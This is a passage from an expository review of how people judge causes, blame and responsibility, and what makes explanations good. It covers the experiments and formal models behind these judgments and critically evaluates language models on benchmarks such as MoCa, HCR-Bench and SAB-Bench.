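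3. When they imagine C happening, they check whether it was sufficient. They imagine the other causes afresh and see whether the outcome still follows.

The strength of C is the share of these checks that succeed:

$$\text{strength} = (1-P(C))\times\text{necessity} + P(C)\times\text{sufficiency}$$

$P(C)$ is the probability of imagining C. It increases with both how common and how proper C is, so $P(C)$ can be low when C is a professor taking pens against the rules, even if the professor does it every day.

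In the pen story, the problem arises only if both people take a pen (a conjunctive structure). Each act is necessary, so necessity is 1. The professor's act is sufficient only if the assistant, A, also takes a pen, so its sufficiency is $P(A)$. The professor's strength is therefore $1-P(C)+P(C)P(A)$. If an allowed act has a normality of 0.9 and a forbidden one 0.2, the results are:

| | Professor's strength | Assistant's strength |
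|---|---|---|
| Both may take pens | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Only the assistant may | 0.98 | 0.28 |

The rule against professors taking pens raises the professor's score because it leads people to imagine the professor not taking one more often, and in that case the problem never occurs. The rule lowers the assistant's score because the assistant's taking a pen is enough to cause the problem only when the professor takes one too, which people now imagine less often.

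The result is different if either act is enough by itself (a disjunctive structure), as it would be if the receptionist had only two pens and needed both. Neither act is then necessary, because the other one also happened, and the formula reduces to $P(C)$. A forbidden act scores 0.2 and an allowed one 0.9, whatever the other person does. The formula therefore predicts that breaking the rule makes someone seem *less* of a cause.

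### Tests of the measure

Nobody had predicted that last effect before, so Icard and colleagues tested it. Participants read about Billy and Suzy, for example in the story of the motion detector, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy had caused the outcome. A second experiment used rare events in place of broken rules. The average ratings were:

| | Both causes necessary | Either cause enough |
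|---|---|---|
| Billy broke a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Billy followed the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| The event was rare | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| The event was common | 4.58 | 4.67 |

In both experiments, abnormality raised the ratings when both causes were necessary and lowered them when either alone was enough. These results come from the 426 people in the first experiment and the 370 in the second who correctly answered questions about the rules and the causal structure.

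Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, derived a further prediction for cases where both causes are necessary. By the formula, breaking a rule raises a person's strength by

$$(P_{\text{allowed}}-P_{\text{forbidden}})\times(1-P(A))$$

The increase should be larger when the other person has also broken a rule, because $P(A)$ is then lower. In one story, Brook and Sam take a library's only two copies of a new book. Each either borrows a copy properly or, barred from borrowing because of late fees, steals one. Among 1,000 participants, stealing raised Sam's rating by 2.75 points if Brook had also stolen a copy and by 2.30 if he hadn't. A second experiment with 3,000 people replaced moral rules with the way a machine or an organ is supposed to work, and the increases were 1.55 and 0.98.

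These results also count against the idea that people divide a fixed amount of causality. If they did, Brook would lose whatever Sam gained by stealing, so Brook's loss should be larger when he had also stolen his copy. Instead, his loss was smaller when he had stolen his copy (0.43 points) than when he had borrowed it (0.88 points).

The evidence for the direction of each effect is strong, but the formula predicts their size less well. In the example with the pens, the rule adds 0.07 to the professor's strength and takes 0.63 from the assistant's. By contrast, stealing in the library experiment raised the thief's rating much more than it lowered the other person's. The formula produces this pattern only if people imagine even an allowed act less than half the time. That's possible, but nobody measured how often participants imagined anything.

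### A rival measure

In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) also assume that people imagine many ways an event could have gone. But in their model, people name the cause most strongly correlated with the outcome across the imagined cases.

Suppose Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins if both are coloured. One box has 1 green ball in 10, and the other has 4 blue balls in 10. She draws a green ball and a blue ball, and wins. People then imagine other rounds similar to the actual one. For each box, they keep the actual draw with probability $s$ and otherwise draw again at the original odds. With $s = 0.73$, the value that best fitted several of the experiments, they imagine a green ball in about 76% of rounds and a blue ball in about 84%. The correlation with winning is 0.75 for the green ball and 0.58 for the blue ball, so people should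 name the rarer green ball as the cause.

The measure of Icard and colleagues also gives the green ball a higher score here, so Quillien and Lucas designed games where the two models make different predictions. In one game, a player draws one ball from each of four boxes and needs three coloured balls to win. In two of the boxes, 1 ball in 10 is coloured, and in the other two, 9 in 10 are. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single one was necessary for the win. The rule of necessity and sufficiency predicts that the likely draws will seem more causal. The 37 participants instead gave higher ratings to the unlikely draws (6.45 against 5.35 on a nine-point scale), as the correlation measure predicts.

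In a second game, the player drew one ball from each of three boxes and needed two coloured balls to win. The boxes held 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls out of 20. When the player drew three coloured balls, people gave the highest rating to the box with even odds. This makes sense because in a typical round the player misses with the first box and succeeds with the third, so the middle one decides the result. But when the player missed with the easiest box, people gave the highest rating to the hardest one. Since the odds were the same in both cases and only the draw differed, this is good evidence that people imagine cases close to what happened.

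Neither measure is clearly better. Gill and colleagues point out that the correlation measure predicts their library result only under special assumptions, whereas the older measure always predicts it. The experiments also used different kinds of norm. Quillien and Lucas varied the odds in games of chance, and it is not obvious how to translate "forbidden" into odds. A more recent proposal, the Exogenous Sampler, specifies the mental steps by which people might reach their answers. In a test described in *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026), it predicted people's judgments about as well as the leading models.

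### Does the wish to blame explain these effects?

Mark Alicke has a simpler explanation of the pen experiment. People disapprove of the professor, want to blame someone, and exaggerate the professor's causal role to justify the blame. He calls this *blame validation*. It could also explain why Billy's wrongdoing makes Suzy seem less of a cause, because people who have found a culprit may want to excuse everyone else.

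Blame can't easily explain the results in cases where either cause was enough to produce the outcome. Billy's behaviour was just as wrong in those stories, yet breaking the rule lowered his causal rating. Kominsky and colleagues also found that one person's wrongdoing lowered another person's causal rating when the outcome was neutral, so there was no harm to excuse anyone for.

Stories about malfunctioning objects test this more directly. In one used by Gill and colleagues, a machine buzzes if a red wire and a black wire both touch the battery. People agreed more strongly that the buzzing occurred because of the red wire if that wire was supposed to be somewhere else. Moral blame, such as blaming whoever built the machine, can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears in a story about two organs in an alien's body, which nobody built.

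Blame may still contribute to the effect. The increase in the library experiment and its companion stories was larger than the increase for wires and organs, as we would expect if blame added to the effect of abnormality. This comparison is rough because the stories and question wording differed. In the first experiment by Icard and colleagues, breaking a rule had a smaller effect in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people don't like to give wrongdoers credit. The studies of bad character that Alicke and colleagues reviewed are also hard to explain by abnormality alone, since a defendant's general character doesn't change how normal a particular act was.

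Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann raise another possibility, that people who are asked whether the professor "caused" the problem think they are being asked whether the professor is accountable for it. This explanation is plausible when the possible cause is a person, but much less so when it is an object such as a wire.

### Omissions

Norms are especially useful for deciding which omissions count as causes. Suppose the plants in Maria's office die because nobody watered them. They would have lived if the colleague responsible for them had watered them, but also if the finance director had. By the but-for test, the omission of everyone who could have watered them is a cause, but people name the colleague, whose job it was. Experiments by Paul Henne and colleagues confirm that norms affect judgments of omissions as well as actions.

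People also tend to name actions as causes more readily than omissions. But they may name a deliberate omission even when the person had no duty to act. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) includes a story about Janet, a factory worker who is responsible for oiling the machines and forgets one. Kate, who works in human resources and isn't responsible for the machines, notices that Janet hasn't oiled it. She knows how to do it but leaves it, and the machine breaks down. The human answer recorded for this story is that Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown.

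The measure of necessity and sufficiency seems to get this wrong. If Kate's omission has a normality of 0.9 and Janet's 0.2, Kate scores only 0.28. Intention may matter separately from normality. Or people may think anyone who notices such a problem should act, in which case Kate also broke a norm. With both omissions at 0.2, her score rises to 0.84. The formula doesn't determine which norms people apply, so it can fit either answer.

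### Testing which norms language models use

In MoCa, Nie and colleagues tested language models on 206 stories, 144 about causes and 62 about whether an act was morally permissible. Two experts labelled each story. For the causal stories, they labelled the causal structure, whether an event was abnormal, which kind of norm was involved, what the person knew, whether the person acted or failed to act, and when each event happened.

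Nie and colleagues estimated a factor's weight as the average share of "yes" answers in stories with the factor minus the average in stories without it. For people, an abnormal event raised the share by about 25 percentage points. The same calculation on a model's answers gives a weight to compare with the human one.

Larger models agreed with people more overall, but the weight they gave each factor didn't move steadily closer to the weight people gave it. A model can agree more on one group of stories and less on another, so overall agreement doesn't show which factors it is responding to. Text-davinci-003 gave abnormal events more weight than people did, while several small models gave them none. GPT-4 had the highest agreement on the moral stories, but no model clearly shared people's view that harm is more acceptable as a side effect than as a means.

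Misreading explains only some of these differences. The researchers asked four models to explain some of their answers that differed from people's. A small model, text-curie-001, misstated the facts in 8 of its 10 explanations of causal stories, but GPT-4 misstated them in none. GPT-4 had apparently understood the stories but weighed the facts differently than people did.

The experiments by Icard and colleagues show that abnormality raises causal ratings in one causal structure and lowers them in the other. A single weight for abnormality averages over both structures, so a model could match the human weight without being sensitive to structure. All of these models are long out of date, and the method is now of more interest than the scores.

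### Giving a model the theory as a procedure

Zhang and colleagues went further and built the psychology into a procedure, HCR-Reasoner. It has three stages, which work as follows for the question about Kate:

1. The language model lists the events in order: Janet doesn't oil the machine, Kate doesn't oil it, and the machine breaks down. It marks Kate's omission as the one to judge.
2. It fills in the factors for each omission. Both are token causes, and each was necessary but not sufficient. Janet broke a norm without meaning to. Kate broke no norm but acted intentionally.
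3. A fixed set of rules gives the answer. If a token cause is not sufficient, the rules count it as "the" cause when it broke a norm or was intentional. Kate's omission was intentional, so the answer is yes.

Other rules cover other causal structures. For example, if several events would each have been enough to produce the outcome, the earliest one counts as the cause. If they happened at the same time, the language model picks the most responsible one, considering norms and intentions. The rules omit the finding that people see the abnormal event as *less* of a cause in this structure.

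To test the procedure, Zhang and colleagues created HCR-Bench, a set of 1,093 questions. They started with 133 stories from an existing benchmark and wrote 30 more questions by asking about a different event in the same story. GPT-4o then rewrote most of these in new settings, for a further 930 questions. Accuracy on the whole set was:

| | Answering directly | With HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.67% | 64.78% |
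| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.87% | 67.52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.49% | 67.61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.20% | 64.96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.68% | 70.54% |
| GPT-4o | 58.65% | 68.07% |
| GPT-4 | 63.77% | 71.82% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.99% | 67.15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.09% | 69.72% |

Four people who answered 100 of the questions, chosen at random, scored between 60% and 69%, averaging 65.75%. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering and had done worst without help, improved the most.

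Most of the improvement came from the rules. With only the first two stages, GPT-4o scored 58.46%, slightly less than when it answered directly. The gains are less impressive than they look because the rules also helped to check the benchmark. The researchers ran them on the correct factors for every rewritten question and confirmed that they gave the recorded answer each time, so a model that uses HCR-Reasoner has rules already known to fit the answer key. GPT-4o's rewritten stories also kept the original answers without people judging the new versions first.

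A better score didn't always come from better reasoning. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each factor in the second stage contributed to a correct final answer. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed roughly the pattern the theory requires. GPT-4 scored highest but relied heavily on whether an event was necessary, which the rules use only to decide which case applies. It made little use of whether the event was a token cause. The researchers suspect it had found a shortcut.

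### What a score on yes-or-no questions means

The 133 original stories came from the causal judgment task in BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used collection of difficult tests for language models. The task has 187 questions, of which 141 ask about causes and 46 about intentions. The answers come from experiments with people, so the task is a fairer test of HCR-Reasoner than the rewritten stories. HCR-Reasoner improved scores on this task too. GPT-4 rose from 66.84% to 75.51%, and the other five models gained about 3 to 12 percentage points.

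The newest scores are for small models. Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally*, had models describe each story from three perspectives and combine these into a summary, with another model checking the result for up to four rounds. The scores changed as follows:

| | Answering directly | With up to four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 61.5% | 64.7% |
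| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.4% | 54.5% |

About 52% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model could match the direct score of Llama 3.2 3B almost exactly by always answering "yes", without reading the stories. Qwen2.5 3B answered "no" to nearly every question. It answered "yes" to only 9.3% of the questions where "yes" was correct, and the added rounds raised this to 18.6%.

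GPT-4 with HCR-Reasoner scored higher than the average person, who scored 69.6%, but this doesn't mean that it judges causes better. The benchmark records only the majority's answer, whether people were unanimous or split 51 to 49. If 60% of people say yes to each question, their average score is 60%, while a model that always predicts the majority's answer scores 100%. That model has learned what most people say, but it could be equally confident about a question that divides people and one that doesn't.

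A yes-or-no label can also hide the effect an experiment was designed to find. In Icard and colleagues' experiment with rare events, rarity raised the average rating from 4.58 to 5.58 when both causes were necessary. Both averages are above the scale's midpoint, so a label based on that midpoint would be "yes" for both versions, and a model that ignored rarity could still match both labels. To find out whether a model responds to norms as people do, researchers need to collect graded ratings and compare how much the model's ratings and people's ratings change from one version of a story to the other.

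## From causing harm to being responsible and to blame

The colleague who should have watered the office plants caused their death, but few people would blame her after learning that she had spent the week in hospital. Psychologists describe people as moving from cause to blame by asking a series of questions in a fairly regular order.

### Three procedures

Kelly Shaver published a model of blame in 1985, and Weiner published a model of responsibility ten years later. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, proposed a third account, the *path model of blame*. With the first two as Yu and colleagues summarise them, the questions are:

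| | Weiner (responsibility) | Shaver (blame) | Path model (blame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was the cause in the person or the situation? | Did a person cause the harm? | Did something happen that broke a norm? |
| 2 | Could the person have controlled it? | Did they foresee the harm? | Did a person cause it? |
| 3 | Were there mitigating circumstances? | Did they intend it? | Did they do it intentionally? |
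| 4 | | Did they act freely or under coercion? | If so, what were their reasons? If not, did they have a duty to prevent it, and could they have? |
| 5 | | Is there a justification or an excuse? | |

Suppose Maria's report is late because she had flu. The cause is in her, but she couldn't control it, so in Weiner's model she isn't responsible. If the report is late because she went home early to look after a sick child, she could have stayed at work, but the circumstances reduce her responsibility. Shaver's questions suit a case where Maria knew the training day would make the report late, but her manager had ordered her to go. She foresaw the delay but didn't intend it, and she had little choice.

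In the path model, what people ask next depends on whether they think the person acted intentionally. If Maria held the report back on purpose, they ask why, and her reason can increase or reduce the blame. If she was late by accident, she had no reason for being late, so they ask whether it was her job to prevent the delay and whether she could have, and they blame her only if both are true.

Malle and colleagues expect people to consider duty before capacity because judging duty usually takes less information. People already know that drivers must avoid hitting pedestrians, but they have to find out whether a particular driver could have stopped in time.

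People can also skip questions that the description already answers. If someone forgot his wife's birthday, the word "forgot" implies that it wasn't intentional, and being her husband gives him a duty to remember. A quick judgment of blame is therefore compatible with the model. Allowing skipped questions makes the model harder to refute, because its defenders can explain a missing step as a shortcut.

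Malle and colleagues did not include a step called "responsibility" in the path model because researchers have used the word for several different things. According to Malle (2021), it can mean causing an outcome, having an obligation, being capable of moral decisions, or deserving blame. When two studies of responsibility disagree, their participants may have understood the word differently.

### The artillery exercise

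Yu and colleagues give an example with three people. During an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, A or B, and lets the platoon leader choose. Workers are cleaning inside A. The general doesn't know this, but the platoon leader does and chooses A anyway. The soldier who carries out the order also knows. The strike injures the workers.

The but-for test doesn't distinguish between the three, since the workers would have been safe if any one of them had acted differently. The path model does:

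| | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped cause the injuries? | Yes, by ordering a strike | Yes, by choosing A | Yes, by carrying it out |
| Injured the workers intentionally? | No | Arguably | Arguably |
| If so, for what reason? | | None that justifies it, since B was available | To obey an order |
| If not, was there a duty to prevent it? | Yes, to check the buildings | Yes | Yes, at least to speak up |
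| Could they have prevented it? | Only if a check would have found the workers | Yes, by choosing B | Perhaps, by warning the general or refusing |
| Likely blame | Low or medium | High | Depends on how far orders excuse |

The platoon leader intended the strike but may not have wanted to hurt anyone, so people could disagree about whether the injuries were intentional. Either way, they would blame the leader heavily.

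The soldier's case is harder. Shaver's model has a separate question about coercion, but in the path model the order has to be treated either as the soldier's reason or as a limit on what the soldier could have done. The path model also doesn't determine which orders justify harming people. That depends on the norms of whoever is judging, and a court martial and the workers' families might apply different norms.

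### What people ask first

In *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*, Guglielmo and Malle (2017) tested whether people look for information in the order the path model predicts. Malle and colleagues describe two kinds of experiment. In one, participants read about something bad and could ask anything to work out who or what was to blame. In the other, the experimenters offered particular kinds of information, which participants could accept or refuse.

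Participants who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked whether someone had caused it. Those who knew that a person had caused it mostly asked whether it was intentional, and those who knew it was intentional asked about reasons. Those who knew it was unintentional often asked whether the person could have prevented it, but also asked about background details and other people who might have been involved. The second kind of experiment gave a similar order, even when people had only two seconds to accept or refuse each offer.

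Another set of experiments tested whether the two paths are separate. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident, and rated how much he was to blame. Then they learned something new and could change their rating. They took longer when the new information gave Eric's reason, which meant he had done it on purpose, than when it was about whether he could have prevented the accident. Surprise alone doesn't explain the delay, which remained even when most of the stories switched from one path to the other.

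### Can blame come first?

In Alicke's blame validation, the wish to blame comes first, which would reverse the order in the path model. In one of his experiments, a driver was speeding home and caused an accident. Participants saw him as more of a cause of the accident when he wanted to hide cocaine than when he wanted to hide a present for his parents.

Malle and colleagues reply that the reason for speeding may be evidence of how the man drove. Participants could have assumed that a man with cocaine to hide drove faster and paid less attention, but the experimenters didn't ask about this.

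They have a similar reply to a study in which a homeowner shot a man who was going through his daughter's dresser. People blamed the homeowner more when the man was the daughter's boyfriend than when he was a burglar with a criminal record. But in the boyfriend case the homeowner was also mistaken about who was in the house, and people may have thought he should have checked. Liane Young and colleagues found in 2010 that people blamed agents with false beliefs about equally whether the outcome was bad or neutral.

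A more direct test is to see how people change their minds. Someone who wants to blame Eric should readily accept evidence against him and resist evidence in his favour. In four studies by Andrew Monroe and Malle, people adjusted their blame ratings about equally in both directions. They also ended up at the same average level as people who received all the information at once.

These results count against the idea that a wish to blame generally distorts the judgment. But they come mainly from the researchers who proposed the path model, and the participants read about strangers. People may be less even-handed when their own colleague has let them down.

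The severity of the harm also seems to matter in a way that the path model doesn't fully explain. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, describes a 2019 study by Kneer and Machery in which people inferred more negligence when the harm was severe, as Malle and colleagues would expect. But they also wanted stiffer penalties for severe harm, even when the researchers controlled for perceived negligence. The overall effect of severity is small. Jennifer Robbennolt's meta-analysis found that severity had an average correlation of 0.08 with judgments of responsibility and 0.17 with blame.

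It is also unclear whether people judge intention before blame. In Knobe's studies of side effects, people said that harming the environment was intentional but helping it was not. *Blaming Mindreaders* describes a "blame-first" model that could explain this, in which people decide who is morally responsible before they decide whether the act was intentional. If that is right, people may say that the platoon leader injured the workers intentionally because they already blame him.

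### A program that assigns blame

Wenji Mao and Jonathan Gratch turned attribution theory into a computer program. A preliminary version, described in *The Social Credit Assignment Problem (Extended Version)* (2003), worked out whom to blame or credit from knowledge of causes and from what the people involved had said to each other. The version in Mao and Gratch (2005) considered physical causes, coercion, intention and foreknowledge.

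The program can't observe what people are thinking, so it has to infer these things from what they do and say and from general knowledge of how plans work. In the artillery exercise, for example, the general's order left the choice of building open, so it didn't force the platoon leader to hit A. If the general had named A, the platoon leader would have had much less choice.

Mao and Gratch (2006) found that the program's inferences were generally consistent with people's, though the results suggested some refinements. Mao and Gratch (2012) reported in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* that a later version predicted people's judgments and made inferences like those of most people.

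Yu, Mao and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that simplifies this approach. Under its rules, a person is responsible only if they could have prevented the harm. Acting under pressure lowers the responsibility rating, while intention, foreknowledge and duty raise it. Blame drops more sharply than responsibility when the person was under pressure or couldn't have foreseen the harm.

The rules matched the human answers on 46.9% of questions about blame, compared with an average of 39.8% for language models, but on only 33.5% of questions about responsibility. The comparison favors the rules because they received the relevant facts as yes-or-no values, while the language models had to find them in the story. Even with these facts and a plausible theory, the rules often failed to match the human answers, which depended on how people weigh the facts.

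### The social attribution benchmark

*SAB-Bench*, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues released in October 2026, has two parts. For the first, they wrote 472 short stories from 11 templates, about events such as a traffic accident, a drowning or a lost document. In most, the characters have no special ties. In the others, one supervises another, as a parent or manager does, or they form a chain of command. The second part has 864 stories based on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. A language model rewrote these posts and removed personal details.

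Two experts in social psychology rated how responsible and how much to blame each character was, in both English and Chinese. Of the resulting 8,800 questions, Yu and colleagues kept only the 7,639 (86.8%) on which the experts agreed. These questions are less varied than 7,639 separate cases would be, because they cover 2,200 characters, with up to four questions about each.

They then tested 32 language models, each with four different prompts. Here are the average results for some of them, together with what a program would score by answering "high" every time:

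| | Exact agreement: responsibility | Exact agreement: blame | Rank correlation: responsibility | Rank correlation: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 32% | 27% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 43% | 35% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 50% | 44% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| GPT-oss, 120 billion | 54% | 49% | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Grok-4.3 | 56% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Always "high" | 43% | 32% | 0 | 0 |

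Grok-4.3 did best of the 32 models, with scores of 58.00% and 0.627 averaged over both judgments. Most of the other commercial models were smaller, cheaper versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, so the leading systems of late 2026 may do better.

Most models scored higher on responsibility than on blame. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because choosing an exact level of blame requires finer moral judgment. The last row of the table helps explain the difference too. The experts answered "high" more often for responsibility, which makes those questions easier to get right by guessing. The 32 models averaged 43.1% on responsibility, hardly better than always answering "high".

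Larger models agreed with the experts more. Among the 23 open models, which ranged from 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, size (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 77% of the variation in exact agreement and 81% of the variation in rank correlation. Factors other than size also mattered, since three successive generations of Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved from 38% to 42% to 48% on responsibility.

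Changing the prompt made less difference. Average exact agreement was 40.5% when the models answered directly, 43.1% when they reasoned step by step, and 41.9% when the prompt listed the five considerations from attribution theory. Listing the considerations therefore helped less than letting the models reason in their own way.

Stories like the artillery exercise were among the hardest. Grok-4.3's ranking of the characters' responsibility correlated at 0.67 with the experts' ranking when the characters had no special ties, but at only 0.32 for chains of command and 0.23 when one character supervised another. Language models seem to have particular trouble judging how responsible people are for what others do under their authority, which would matter to anyone using one to review an accident at work.

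### What two experts can stand for

Because Yu and colleagues dropped every question on which the two experts disagreed, the benchmark leaves out many of the cases that people find difficult. The same two experts rated both the English and Chinese versions, so the benchmark provides little evidence about cultural differences.

The experts received definitions of the four answers before they started, but the prompts for the language models gave only the words "high", "medium", "low" and "no". "Medium" responsibility, for example, was defined for the experts as a substantial contribution with some mitigating factor, such as limited knowledge or control. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what "medium" means, and a fairer test would give the models the same definitions. Rank correlation is less sensitive to this problem.

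The instructions also asked the experts to consider intention, knowledge, control and duty. This makes their answers more consistent, but the benchmark therefore can't show that people consider these things without prompting. Guglielmo and Malle's experiments are better evidence for that, since their participants chose their own questions.

### Changing one consideration inside a model

To find out how language models reach these answers, Yu and colleagues examined five small ones: two Llama models, two Qwen models and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They trained probes for intention, freedom of action, foreknowledge, the ability to prevent the harm, and duty.

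The probes were about as accurate at the end of the question (74% on average) as just before the model answered (71%), and guessing would give 50%. The models therefore encoded much of this information before they started to reason in writing.

The researchers then changed the hidden state much as Tak and colleagues had done for appraisals, pushing it along or against a probe's direction just before the model answered. If the original answer was "low" or "medium", they tried both directions and counted the change as a success only if one push raised the answer and the other lowered it. A consideration passed if this worked for significantly more than half of the questions, and worked better than both a push in a random direction and a push based on shuffled labels.

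The tests for intention and duty succeeded in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the way through the network. Across all considerations, 33 of 50 tests succeeded at 60% depth, compared with 6 at 20% depth and 9 at the last layer. The tests for the ability to prevent the harm had the fewest successes. Foreknowledge affected both judgments in the Llama models, but only responsibility in the Qwen models.

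Intention and duty were also the easiest considerations for the probes to detect, which probably explains part of this result. If a probe finds the direction for a consideration only roughly, pushing along it will have an unreliable effect, even if the model uses that consideration. So the weak results for the ability to prevent harm don't show that the models don't use it.

The stories may also make duty unusually easy to detect. In the templates, a role such as parent or supervisor determines a character's duty, so the probe may partly be detecting who is in charge. Whether a character could have prevented an accident depends on details that vary more from story to story.

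The experiment tested each consideration separately, so it doesn't show whether the models follow anything like the path model. If they do, strengthening the signal for duty should raise blame mainly when the harm was unintentional. The researchers could check this by comparing the effect in stories of intentional and unintentional harm.

### Similar verdicts on a whistleblower

A language model can agree with people about how good or bad someone is but disagree about that person's motives. Wu and Dreher (2026) found this in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. They used a story about a doctor, Bauer, who learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatments that never took place. Bauer either does nothing or reports the fraud to the hospital, the authorities or a national newspaper.

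Other researchers had already given the story to two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. Each person read one version and rated Bauer's motives and moral character from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher asked five language models the same questions: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss 120B. For each group, they collected 200 answers from each model for each version of the story. For each answer, they gave the model an age, a gender and a student status to match the people in that group.

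The table shows how much the average ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the group of 125.

| | People | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Wanted to do their duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted to benefit themselves | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
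| Wanted to harm others | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both rated Bauer more favorably for reporting the fraud, and both gave higher ratings for sense of duty. But only the models gave higher ratings for the wish to help others. This difference is too large to be due to chance in the human sample, where the 95% confidence interval for the change in this rating ran from −0.50 to 0.48. People's ratings of the wish to help also barely changed in the larger group.

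Although the human average was almost zero, people's ratings varied somewhat with whom Bauer told. They rated the wish to help at 3.24 when Bauer did nothing, slightly higher when Bauer told the hospital or the authorities, and only 2.80 when Bauer went to the newspaper. Of the five models, only Llama, the smallest, also gave a lower rating for going to the newspaper than for staying silent. The other four rated the wish to help almost as high for the newspaper as for the hospital.

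People also suspected a wish to harm others in the newspaper story more strongly than the models did. They rated this wish at 3.68, up from 2.06 when Bauer did nothing, while the models' ratings for the newspaper story ranged from 1.32 to 2.63. The suspicion was more closely related to opinions of Bauer's character in people than in four of the five models. That comparison is less certain, because many of the models' ratings were close to the ends of the scale, which can make a relationship look weaker.

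### Language models as simulated participants

These differences matter because some researchers use language models in place of human participants. A simulated survey is fast and cheap, and can help predict the average result of an experiment. Wu and Dreher cite a study of 156 experiments in psychology and management in which language models reproduced simple effects more reliably than interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The models also often exaggerated effect sizes.

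In the whistleblower study, each model's average judgments of character had a correlation of at least 0.9 with those of the smaller human group, but each correlation comes from only four data points, one for each version of the story. Llama's correlation was 0.92, although it rated Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08). People rated his character clearly higher for going to the newspaper (3.38) than for staying silent (2.70).

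Collecting more answers from the same model would give a more precise estimate of what that model tends to answer, but this may still differ from what people think. The invented ages and other details also didn't add much variety. An age difference of nearly 16 years changed the models' average ratings of motives by at most 0.22 points, though the researchers couldn't calculate the same figure for people from the published data.

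Wu and Dreher also found that the larger human group, whose members read that they had heard about the events some time later, rated duty 0.34 points lower than the smaller group did. The models' ratings changed by less than 0.1. This is weak evidence that models fail to reproduce the effect of hearing a story second-hand, because the two human groups also differed in age and in how the original researchers had recruited them.

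The study used one story, and its models are now old, but its method of comparing motives as well as verdicts and checking each version of the story separately would work for newer models. Without these checks, a hospital that tested a new reporting policy on simulated staff might expect colleagues to see a whistleblower who went to the press as helpful, when real colleagues would be more likely to suspect that the whistleblower wanted to do harm.

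## What makes an explanation good to its hearer

People who have worked out what caused an event and who is to blame often have to explain it to someone else. A correct explanation can still fail because it answers a question the listener didn't ask or repeats what they already know.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things and identifies four findings that Miller thought most AI researchers didn't know. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. They expect to hear only one or two of the many causes. They want an explanation that takes account of what they already know, and they find probabilities unsatisfying unless they come with a cause.

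### Compared with which alternative?

Suppose Maria's bank uses software that has learned from past customers which loans to refuse. For someone with her income, it refuses a loan of $10,000 only if the applicant has both a record of missed payments and another loan. Maria missed two credit card payments three years ago, and this spring she bought a car on credit. The software refuses her application for $10,000, and she asks the bank why.

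Hilton argues that every such question has an unspoken "rather than" in it. People treat whatever the two cases share as background and give the difference between them as the explanation. The right answer for Maria therefore depends on her contrast case:

| Maria wants to know why the bank refused her... | What the two cases share | What answers her question |
|---|---|---|
| ...when it approved the same loan last year | The missed payments | The car loan |
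| ...when it approved Ben, who earns the same and also has a car loan | The car loan | The missed payments |
| ...and didn't offer her a smaller loan | Both | The software can only accept or refuse the amount requested |

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, point out that a question like this can be easier to answer than a plain "why?", because the explainer only needs to know what differs between the two cases. A clerk comparing Maria with Ben doesn't need to know how the software treats income, because the two have the same income.

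It may be harder to find out which comparison the listener has in mind. Miller suggests that software could use the normal case by default. A program that diagnoses glaucoma, for example, could compare the patient with typical people who don't have it. That's reasonable, but it could puzzle Maria if the bank mentions her missed payments, because they didn't stop it from lending to her last year. Builders of counterfactual explanations usually choose the comparison in advance by taking the opposite decision as the contrast case.

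### Which causes to leave out

Even a short story has too many causes to list. Hilton diagrammed the causal chain in a story about Mr Jones's fatal drive home, and it contained over 20 events and 30 causes. People tend to pick out the abnormal causes, but the choice also depends on who is explaining. The philosopher Hanson imagined a road death with four explanations that could all be right: a physician would attribute it to haemorrhage, a barrister to negligent driving, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning.

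Leaving out causes can mislead the hearer. If the bank tells Maria only about the car loan, she may conclude that it refuses everyone who has one. Kulesza and colleagues studied this problem with software that recommended songs, varying whether its explanations were correct and how many of the causes they covered. Miller reports that people understood the software most accurately when its explanations were both correct and complete, although these took more effort to use. Correct but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification.

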